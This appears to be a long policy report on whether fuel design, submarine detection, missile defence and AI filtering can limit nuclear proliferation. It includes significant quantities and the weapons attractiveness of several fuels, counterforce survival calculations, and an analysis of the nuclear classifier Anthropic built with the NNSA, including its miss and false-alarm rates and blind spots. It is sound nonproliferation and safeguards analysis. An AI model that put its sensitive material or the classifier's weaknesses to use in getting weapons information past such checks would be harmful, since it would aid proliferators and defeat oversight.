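The IAEA exempts plutonium from safeguards if it contains at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off so much heat that engineers use it to power spacecraft. Bernstein and colleagues note that the 8 kg significant quantity applies only to plutonium with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238.

Some designers think much less plutonium-238 would be enough. *Proliferation-proof Uranium/Plutonium and Thorium/Uranium Fuel Cycles*, a book from a German scientific publisher, argues that above certain concentrations of the isotope, it is technically impossible to make a weapon from power-reactor plutonium. The National Academies committee disagrees, considering nearly every mixture of plutonium isotopes at least somewhat attractive for weapons and making an exception only at 80 per cent plutonium-238. The plutonium in ordinary spent fuel contains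 a few per cent at most, far below that level.

The heat barrier also fades over time, because plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, while that of plutonium-239 is many thousands of years. A mixture that started with 80 per cent plutonium-238 and 20 per cent plutonium-239 would be about 67 per cent plutonium-238 after 88 years and would no longer qualify for the exemption.

### Thorium and uranium-232

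Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction, but in a reactor some of it turns into uranium-233, which can. A little uranium-232 also forms, and one of the products of its decay emits penetrating gamma rays. Supporters of thorium argue that the radiation makes the uranium too dangerous to steal or handle. The German book proposes adding uranium-232 to ordinary low-enriched fuel so that nobody would want to enrich it.

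The gamma rays would hinder thieves and make smuggled material easier to detect, but they are less of an obstacle to a state that can work behind shielding. American laboratory researchers found that uranium-233 remains highly attractive for weapons at any practical concentration of uranium-232.

Dilution protects uranium-233 better than radiation does. ThorCon, a reactor company, told the National Academies committee in 2021 about a design that after eight years would have contained around 400 kg of uranium-233, or 50 significant quantities, mixed with 10.6 tonnes of uranium-238. The committee judged the mixture about as unattractive for weapons as low-enriched uranium. ThorCon later dropped thorium because it worried about getting the more highly enriched uranium that the design also needed.

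Thorium would make part of inspectors' work harder, because the IAEA has no official definition of "low-enriched" uranium-233 and its methods for uranium and plutonium fuels don't apply to thorium fuels.

### Coated-particle fuel

Coated-particle fuel consists of uranium grains the size of poppy seeds, each sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic. In a pebble-bed reactor, thousands of these grains sit inside graphite balls that move slowly through the core. X-energy, which is developing one such reactor, told the committee that its design was "extremely proliferation-resistant" because the particles are hard to crack and there is little experience of reprocessing them.

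Each fresh ball contains only 7 grams of uranium, so a significant quantity would take about 69,000 balls, or nearly a third of the core. Inspectors could hardly miss the sudden loss of that many.

A gradual loss of fuel balls would be harder to notice, since they have no serial numbers and circulate while the reactor runs. A station with four of these reactors would receive about 10 million balls over 40 years, and existing counters have error rates of 0.1 to 5 per cent. The design that makes the fuel tedious to steal therefore makes it hard to account for, like material in a bulk-handling plant.

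The committee doubted that the coating would remain an obstacle for long. X-energy is developing a way to recover uranium from faulty particles at its fuel factory, to save money and reduce waste. A state that could make this fuel economically would probably also know how to recover its uranium, at least before the fuel had been in a reactor. The bulky graphite may also give the industry a reason to learn how to take spent fuel apart. Much of the protection comes from a lack of experience, and the industry is already gaining that experience for commercial reasons.

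### The Bathke studies

Charles Bathke, Bartley Ebbinghaus, Brian Collins and colleagues from US laboratories compared many of these materials in a paper that the American Nuclear Society published in 2012. They assumed that details of weapon design will one day be common knowledge. Controlling the material would then matter even more, and it would be important to know which materials an adversary would want.

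The researchers examined the products of five kinds of reprocessing, including one for thorium fuel and one that refines spent fuel electrically. Several of these methods leave plutonium mixed with other elements to make it less useful for weapons. The researchers gave each mixture a score, called a figure of merit, based on how much of it a weapon would need and how much heat and radiation it gave off. They used several versions of the score to account for different adversaries, including capable states and small groups. They then converted the results into the attractiveness levels that the Department of Energy uses to decide how to protect material at its own sites.

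They found no "silver bullet" that would justify relaxing international safeguards or physical security. All fissile material needed rigorous safeguards against diversion by a state and the highest level of protection against theft.

The conclusion covers only the processes examined, so it doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. A score based on the material also leaves out how hard the material would be to obtain and what the state wants it for. But the conclusion is consistent with the 1946 statement and the reviews of the 1970s, even though those groups looked at different fuels. The Department of Energy, which requested the work, was developing new reprocessing methods at the time and would have had good reason to welcome a more favourable result.

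### The case for delay and lower cost

A modest argument for these fuels is that they make weapons slower and more expensive to obtain. If stolen material needs months of extra processing, the police have that much longer to find it. Few designers would now argue that a fuel can replace inspectors.

Delay also reduces inspectors' work. The IAEA checks low-enriched uranium less often than separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a plant whose only material is uranium enriched below 20 per cent needs fewer visits. This is compatible with the conclusion of Bathke and colleagues, who rejected relaxing current standards, because those standards already take the type of material into account.

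The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has started to present the idea to companies as a way to save money. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency has helped ten American companies plan for safeguards and security early in plant design. Drilling a hole in a finished wall for an IAEA camera can cost over $100,000. The agency now also offers to help companies make their reactors more resistant to proliferation, for example by adjusting the core so that it makes less plutonium. The *Sentinel* promotes American reactor exports and gives no results for the new service yet, so the savings it describes come from cameras and guards, not from different fuel.

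Some barriers also hinder inspectors. A reactor with a sealed core that lasts 20 years gives its operator little chance to remove fuel, which the IAEA sees as an advantage. But inspectors normally check a core when the operator opens it to refuel, and they would not have that opportunity for 20 years.

### Converting research reactors

The strongest evidence that changing fuel can work comes from research reactors. These small reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, and designers in the 1960s and 1970s often chose highly enriched uranium because it packs the most uranium-235 into a small core. Many of the reactors are on university campuses, which are harder to guard than military sites. Besides the risk of theft, a government could divert the fuel itself. In 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from its research reactors'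 fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

The United States began helping reactor operators switch to low-enriched fuel in 1978. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) counts 111 facilities that have converted or verifiably shut down. An earlier NNSA total of 109 included five plants that make medical isotopes, so the newer total probably does too. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* counts only the reactors that changed fuel, of which there are 71, and says that almost 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium has left research reactor sites.

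NTI's *Risky Business* reports that isotope producers used 40 to 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year at the turn of the century and now use none. Several of these conversion projects looked technically doubtful as recently as 2006.

The remaining reactors are difficult to convert to low-enriched fuel. A fuel maker who replaces uranium enriched to 90 per cent with uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent has to fit about four and a half times as much uranium into the same space to keep the same amount of uranium-235. Existing low-enriched fuels aren't dense enough for the most powerful research reactors, so metallurgists are developing new ones from an alloy of uranium and molybdenum.

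The 111th conversion, of two experimental cores at Kyoto University, took about ten years and required a new type of uranium-molybdenum fuel. A South Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and the French company Framatome pressed the powder and designed an aluminium casing. At the end of 2025, the facility was still waiting for permission to restart.

NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists the high-performance reactors meant to use the new fuels, including five in the United States and one each in Belgium, France and Germany. Belgium's nuclear research centre has submitted a safety assessment for converting its BR2 reactor, according to gHale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (2026). In November, World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reported that Framatome had made the first test plates for the German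 reactor, using depleted uranium. Kazakhstan has made experimental fuel for its IGR reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

Elsewhere, the obstacle is political. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2016 that 74 civilian reactors still used highly enriched uranium or planned to. According to NS Energy, Russia had more than 40 per cent of them and faced obstacles that weren't technical. A better fuel would do little where a government doesn't want to convert its reactors.

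The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) notes that a state with enrichment plants can enrich the new fuel further, a limit of conversion that the scientists of 1946 would have recognised. The programme's main achievement has been to remove material that thieves, or a state without enrichment plants, could have used.

### The dispute over fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent

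Many of the converted reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. Companies that design small power reactors also want HALEU because it allows higher power and longer-lasting fuel, as Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* explains. But power reactors need much more of it. X-energy's reactor would need about 1.5 tonnes for its first core. In March 2026 NNSA brought 1.7 tonnes from Japan to the United States, which is enough to fill that core only once, though it was the largest international uranium shipment that NNSA's conversion office has ever made.

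In June 2024 an article in *Science* by Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel challenged the assumption that such fuel is safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarises their claim that high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) can be used in weapons without further enrichment. It warns against making HALEU a standard fuel without restrictions based on a security review by several government agencies. Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) argues for placing large enough amounts in the strictest security category, which doesn't currently apply to uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent.

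The American Nuclear Society's *Open letter to Science* (2024) objected to the article on behalf of more than 10,000 members, though it accepted that the risks need continual evaluation. The laboratory studies lend the industry some support, describing HALEU as "unattractive" or "impractical, but not impossible" as a weapons material. An IAEA expert told the National Academies committee that HALEU would give a state little advantage over ordinary reactor fuel, since a state with modern centrifuges could enrich either fairly quickly. Other experts thought that widespread use of HALEU could significantly affect safeguards.

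Part of the disagreement is about who the adversary is. HALEU matters little to a state with a large enrichment plant. It could matter more to a state with a small secret plant, because much of the enrichment has already been done. It matters most to thieves if the critics are right that it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Outsiders can't settle whether the critics are right, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's full analysis is classified.

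The existing rules don't settle it either. The 10 per cent line between Categories II and III dates from 1975. When American regulators adopted it, their stated concern was that stolen uranium might reach another country for enrichment, not that terrorists might use it directly. IAEA safeguards have no line at 10 per cent, and the committee couldn't find out whether the difference had a technical reason or was a historical accident.

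The two sides disagree less about what to do next. The National Academies committee recommended a risk assessment a year before the *Science* article. In 2021 a former regulator and two X-energy employees wrote that current American rules don't provide adequate security for HALEU. NNSA (2025) replied to the article that it planned to commission a study from the National Academies. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) quotes the agency's head as saying the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form.

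The critics' call for a review before companies order fuel by the tonne seems justified, even if the direct danger turns out to be small. Stricter rules could require armed guards at every site, and small reactors need low staffing to be affordable. Finding out whether stricter rules are needed would be much cheaper before choosing a fuel than after building the reactors.

### What an answerer could add

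A new fuel is mainly a materials problem, so a question-answering system might be more useful here than where the obstacle is consent. It might find a low-enriched fuel dense enough for the research reactors that have yet to convert from highly enriched uranium, or a power-reactor design that performs as well with less than 10 per cent enrichment. This is conjecture, and the fuel would still need years of testing. Lightbridge, a company developing a new power-reactor fuel, removed its first samples from an Idaho test reactor in May 2026 and then had to let them cool for several months before anyone could examine them (Lightbridge 2026). The Idaho reactor is itself still waiting to convert. The system could reduce the number of failed candidates, but regulators would still want measurements from real fuel.

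Even a perfect fuel would leave enrichment and reprocessing plants in place, and a state with either kind of plant could make weapons material whatever fuel its reactors used. Low-enriched uranium comes from enrichment plants, and countries are building more of them. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, expects two large Chinese plants to start running as early as the end of 2026. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* describes a think tank's campaign for commercial reprocessing in the United States, though its report's lead author works for a company designing a reprocessing plant.

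A question-answering system could also weaken some existing barriers. Isotopic dilution would be weakened least, because reversing it takes a physical plant as well as knowledge. Coated particles are more vulnerable, since much of their protection comes from how few people know how to recover the material on an industrial scale. A system that could design a tougher particle could probably also explain how to take it apart.

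Asking the system whether a fuel is useless for weapons would be riskier than asking it for a better fuel. To answer properly, the system would have to look for ways to use the fuel in a weapon, and any it found would be as valuable to a weapon builder as to a regulator. Its operators could avoid most of this danger by asking for dense fuels with lower enrichment, which laboratories can test without anyone working out how to misuse them.

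## Finding missiles and submarines, and shooting missiles down

Most governments would be glad if inspectors found every hidden nuclear plant, but states with hidden nuclear missiles rely on hiding them to prevent war. A detector that exposed those missiles, or a system that shot missiles down, could make war more likely even if its builders only wanted to defend themselves.

### Deterrence by retaliation

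A nuclear-armed state deters attack by threatening to retaliate, and the threat works only if the attacker expects some of the state's weapons to survive. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways to protect an arsenal from such an attack. A state can put missiles in reinforced silos, hide them on trucks or submarines, or build more than an attacker could destroy.

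A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to act early in a crisis. It might let local commanders decide when to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its radars report an attack, which leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) warns that vulnerable command systems can also lead states to take risky steps to protect their arsenals. The state with the better detectors may also feel some pressure to act quickly, since its chance to disarm the opponent might not last.

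### Lieber and Press's calculations

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was making it easier to destroy an arsenal in a first strike. It began with silos, which don't move. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is roughly the chance that the warhead works multiplied by the chance that it lands close enough. For a warhead from an American submarine, the paper put the chance of destroying a silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and 90 per cent in 2017. Shortly before the paper came out, Inside Science gave the 2017 figure as 80 per cent.

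Accuracy also makes it practical to aim several warheads at one silo, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. A warhead that exploded too far away to destroy the silo could still destroy or deflect the next one. If warheads are accurate enough never to miss, they fail only by breaking down on the way, which doesn't interfere with the warheads behind them.

If an attacker sends two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead independently has a 9 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about 166 silos would survive on average. With an 80 per cent chance, eight would survive, and with a 90 per cent chance, two. Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions with little fallout. Ludvik thinks the prospect of few civilian deaths makes a first strike much more attractive, especially in a crisis.

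Mobile missiles are easy to destroy but hard to find. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's in 1991. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and estimated how much of the network modern sensors could cover. They argued that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors now provide more continuous coverage and send data to commanders faster, so a launcher has less time to move unseen. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise found a "growing ability" to attack mobile nuclear forces.

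### What the critics replied

In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, critics accepted the point about silos but thought it had limited strategic importance. Only the United States and Russia then kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and experts had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, which is one reason states also use submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. The point matters somewhat more now because China has since built around 300 silos.

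The evidence about hidden weapons is weaker. Ludvik notes that current submarine capabilities are secret, so Lieber and Press relied on Cold War data about Soviet submarines. They also conceded in a footnote that their North Korean results don't apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for their judgement about American missile submarines.

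Countries that hide their missiles can also respond with decoys, tunnels and jamming. A government planning a first strike could never rehearse it against the real opponent, so its sensors, missiles and communications would have to work together for the first time while the other side tried to disrupt them. It would also have to destroy almost all of the opponent's missiles and submarines, since one American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles, most with several warheads each.

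Great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear powers, but according to Ludvik they never carried one out. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, so the record is weak evidence that the small powers' weapons would have survived a strike.

### The chance that one weapon survives

Suppose a state has N hidden weapons. An attacker finds each one with probability p, independently of the others, and destroys every weapon it finds. The chance that it finds all of them is p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one survives is

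1 − pᴺ

| Chance of finding each weapon (p) | 10 weapons | 50 weapons | 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

With 50 weapons, raising p from 50 to 90 per cent has almost no effect on the chance that at least one survives, but raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts that chance from 99.5 to 39 per cent. When N × (1 − p) is small, it roughly equals the chance that at least one weapon survives, so halving the share that the attacker misses roughly halves that chance. An arsenal could therefore seem secure through many improvements in detection and then become vulnerable after one or two more.

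The formula is too optimistic if the weapons share a weakness. A stolen code or a newly discovered noise could expose a whole fleet at once. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines. The chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand if the searches are independent, but one in two if a single flaw determines whether the attacker finds all of them or none.

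Even a small risk shared by all the submarines can greatly raise the chance that an attacker finds every one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has a method that finds every submarine, and that otherwise it finds each one independently with a probability of 44 per cent. The overall chance of finding any particular submarine is still about 50 per cent. But the chance of finding all ten is about 10 per cent, a hundred times higher than if the attacker found each one independently with a probability of 50 per cent.

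Correlation between losses doesn't change the average number of survivors, but it makes losing everything more likely. Keeping several kinds of weapon helps, because a method that finds submarines probably won't find trucks. One conjecture is that a detection method from a superintelligent system might create this shared risk, since it could work against every submarine of the same type.

### Whether the oceans will become transparent

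The best-known prediction that submarines will become easy to detect comes from *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. They used subjective logic, a formal way of combining uncertain judgements, to estimate how detection would develop, and concluded that by the 2050s, progress in hiding submarines would only reduce the probability of detection from "very likely" to "likely".

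A disarming strike would require more than "likely" detection of each submarine. If "likely" meant an 80 per cent chance for each of ten submarines, and the detections were independent, there would still be an 89 per cent chance that at least one escaped detection. An attacker would also need to locate all the submarines at the same moment, which is harder than detecting each of them at some point during a patrol.

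In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. Part of his argument is about false alarms, which hamper the search for submarines much as they hamper the search for hidden plants in satellite images. Searching a large, noisy area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 24 false contacts a day.

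Submarines also move, sometimes into water that the searcher has already checked. If T is the time needed to sweep an area once, the standard formula for a random search gives the chance of having met the submarine by time t as

1 − e^(−t/T)

A search three times as long as a single sweep has a 95 per cent chance of finding the submarine, and with more time the chance never quite reaches 100. This assumes a perfect sensor and a submarine that isn't trying to evade it.

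So far, submarines have become quieter faster than listening has improved. British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar, which sends out sound pulses and listens for echoes, can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away and avoid them. Radar satellites can sometimes detect surface disturbances, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably track a deep, slow submarine in the open ocean.

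He mainly argues that new sensors will help the owners of submarines sooner than they help the hunters. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, where they can install and maintain equipment more easily than in a distant ocean. The United States relies instead on tens of millions of square kilometres of open water. These advantages aren't permanent. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

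AI has led some forecasters to make bolder predictions about finding submarines. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, predicted that networks of intelligent machines would make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. An expert named Stupples estimates that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, cautioned that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the submarines' signatures.

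Even if the Chinese figure were right, it would not guarantee a successful first strike. The United States has 14 missile submarines. If all were at sea and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 50 per cent. Few governments would accept those odds, but one that believed it was about to be attacked might.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection, and he called the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

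Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger case on current evidence because they consider the whole task of finding and following submarines. But a forecast over several decades depends on nobody finding a useful signal that today's researchers have overlooked. A superintelligent system might find one, though this is conjecture and there may be no such signal.

### Missile defence

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. They later reduced the limit to one site. Supporters reasoned that a country able to stop retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and that its opponent would build more missiles to get through.

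The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying that it needed protection from terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Russia called the decision a mistake and announced the day after the withdrawal that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as answers to American missile defence. China reacted more mildly at first but has since greatly enlarged its arsenal, and analysts often cite missile defence as one of several reasons.

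The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) notes that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. They could matter more after a successful American counterforce attack. Suppose only ten enemy missiles survived, each with one warhead and no decoys, and the United States fired four interceptors at each. If every interceptor had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 52 per cent. A Russian or Chinese planner therefore has to consider American interceptors and American counterforce together.

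President Trump ordered a much larger system in January 2025, now called Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during the three to five minutes when their engines are burning. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office calculated that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites. Each satellite would last five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. If the same ratio held for larger attacks, each missile an opponent added to the salvo would require 780 more satellites.

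The budget office estimated that the whole system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years and said it still couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, estimates $185 billion and says the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building". He has also told lawmakers the orbital interceptors won't go into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that he warned the effort would probably end without additional funding.

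In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the programme "deeply destabilizing", although a Kremlin spokesman later that month described it as a sovereign matter for the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) identifies two narrower purposes, defending against hostile states with small arsenals and defending against attacks meant to eliminate a country's leadership (decapitation). A system limited to those purposes would threaten Russia much less. But building more missiles takes years, so Russian planners have to consider what the United States could add later.

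*The Missile Defense “Arms Race” Myth* (2021), in a US Air Force journal, disputes that missile defence causes arms races and describes American policy as an effort to stay ahead of rogue states. The Atlantic Council article argues that the United States needs better defences because Russia and China are fielding highly manoeuvrable weapons, though Putin had presented some of Russia's as a response to American defences.

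### Answers to leave off a defence-first list

The operators of a question-answering system should not ask it for methods of tracking missile submarines, locating mobile launchers or finding weaknesses in the systems that carry launch orders. They should probably also avoid asking for designs for large-scale missile defence, since opponents would start responding before anyone had built it. It would be safer to ask for ways to make submarines quieter or reduce false alarms in warning systems. Helping a state hide its existing weapons can be stabilising, but helping it hide a new enrichment plant is dangerous.

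The distinction is hard to maintain at sea. Stefanick expects navies to protect their missile submarines with the same sensors they could use to hunt an opponent's. A method for detecting a quiet intruder near a naval base might also detect a missile submarine elsewhere. Keeping the answer secret wouldn't remove the danger, because a rival government might still suspect that the question had been asked. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers attacks on data centres as one possible response to AI that could enable a disarming strike.

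Some strategists have argued for similar restraint without referring to superintelligence. A 2020 article in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, suggested that states may need to limit the anti-submarine capabilities they deploy to keep nuclear relationships stable. *Counterforce Revisited* (Fetter and Glaser, 2005) allowed that planning to destroy a small nuclear force might be worth the danger under narrow conditions, but warned that relying on counterforce to support a more assertive foreign policy would unjustifiably increase the probability of nuclear war.

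Lieber and Press disagreed in 2017 and urged the United States to improve its counterforce capabilities. They thought better capabilities could discourage opponents from starting a conventional war and protect Americans and their allies if deterrence failed. They also doubted that restraint would achieve much, because conventional military power depends on the same sensors and precise weapons, which the United States would improve anyway.

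By 2023, Lieber and Press were looking for ways to avoid a new arms competition with Russia and China. *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) proposed that the United States reconsider its prohibition on deliberately targeting civilians. A state that targets only weapons needs more of its own whenever an opponent adds to its arsenal, whereas the number needed to threaten cities does not grow in the same way. Their point that sensors will improve anyway is harder to rebut, but ordinary progress gives the owners of submarines and mobile missiles years to adapt, and a sudden answer from a superintelligent system might not.

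## Filtering nuclear questions put to AI systems today

AI companies already face a small version of the problem that operators of a superintelligent question-answering system would face. They want their chatbots to answer nuclear questions from students, engineers and inspectors without helping anyone build a weapon. One of their main tools is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email.

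### The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, could not easily build a nuclear classifier alone, because much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is secret. It worked with the NNSA, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile and in April 2024 began testing whether Claude would give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

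After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, which announced the classifier in August 2025, explains how they built it from the list and tested it. To protect the NNSA's secrets and users' privacy, they used invented prompts instead of real conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

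The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. Because all its errors were missed harmful prompts, the 5.2 per cent miss rate and 3.8 per cent overall error rate imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

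Eighty prompts are too few to measure false alarms well. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. Because misuse is rare, small differences in this rate matter a great deal, as they do in searches for hidden sites in satellite images. The table assumes a million conversations about nuclear topics, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones.

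| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. Many false alarms are acceptable if a flag only triggers a second review, but they would turn away a lot of students if each flag blocked an answer.

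Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations but doesn't seem to have published detection or false-alarm rates for them. The one catch it describes involved its own testers, who were deliberately typing worrying prompts without knowing the classifier was running. The 94.8 per cent figure is also probably optimistic. Anthropic generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects kinds of dangerous questions the agency hadn't thought of.

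Little has been published since. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. The NNSA does the testing and gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. The arrangement is rather like an information barrier around a warhead, in that it protects the secrets but requires outsiders to trust the result. Anthropic itself can't check most of it.

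### Nuclear weapons in the companies' safety policies

In 2025 and 2026 the largest AI companies concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which capabilities require stronger protections. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and by May the weapons threshold it was revising covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on nuclear weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three dangers from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and nuclear weapons aren't among them, though the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

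OpenAI made a similar change. Its *o3-mini System Card* of January 2025 gave one joint rating, "Medium", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* separated "tracked" categories, which have formal thresholds, from "research" categories, which the company only studies, and put nuclear and radiological weapons in the research group. The *GPT-5 System Card* later rated the model "High" for biology and chemistry. Amazon's framework still covers all four kinds of weapon, but the automated tests described in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) are about biology and chemistry.

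Anthropic says it concentrated first on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. A further reason might be that learning about plutonium doesn't give someone the material itself. This is a good reason to worry less about nuclear questions from individuals, but it is less reassuring about governments, which can build plants to produce it.

There are few public measurements of AI models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, and they are old. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 70 per cent on 87 multiple-choice questions about radiological and nuclear topics, including enrichment technology and the evasion of detectors. OpenAI also hired nine outside experts to question a version that it hadn't trained to refuse. The company ran these tests itself, although Jake Hecla of MIT wrote the multiple-choice questions. The results are weak evidence about the much stronger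 models of 2026.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation, tested models on 151 policy scenarios, including 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 on non-proliferation. How often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which state it was advising and, for some models, on how the question was framed. Two hostile governments could hardly both rely on a question-answering system that showed the same bias on safeguards. The benchmark doesn't test technical knowledge, and there seems to be no public, independent measurement of that for any current model.

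### The same question from an inspector and an evader

An inspector might ask how much plutonium could go missing from a plant before the accounts revealed it, and so might a plant manager planning to divert some. The question and the correct answer are the same for both, so a classifier that reads only the text has to treat the two people alike. Better training wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show who is asking or why.

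People who work on detection routinely ask about evasion. Hecla, who wrote OpenAI's questions, had earlier simulated a method for verifying warheads, and designing such a method requires thinking about how a host might cheat.

Anthropic's test couldn't measure this problem, since every prompt had a single correct label. The company acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas. Reading more of a conversation can help, as it did with the news from the Middle East. It would probably help less with questions about safeguards, because inspectors have to imagine how a state might cheat.

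For a question of this kind, the keepers can only decide whether answering everyone does more good than harm. Let p be the share of evaders among the people who ask it, B the benefit of answering one honest person, and H the extra harm from answering one evader. Answering everyone is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

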